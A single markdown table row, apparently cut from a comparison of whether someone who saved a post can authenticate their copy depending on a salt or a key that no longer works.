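| Person who saved the post | Their copy, which they can't authenticate without the salt | Their copy, which they can authenticate | Their copy, with a key that no longer works |
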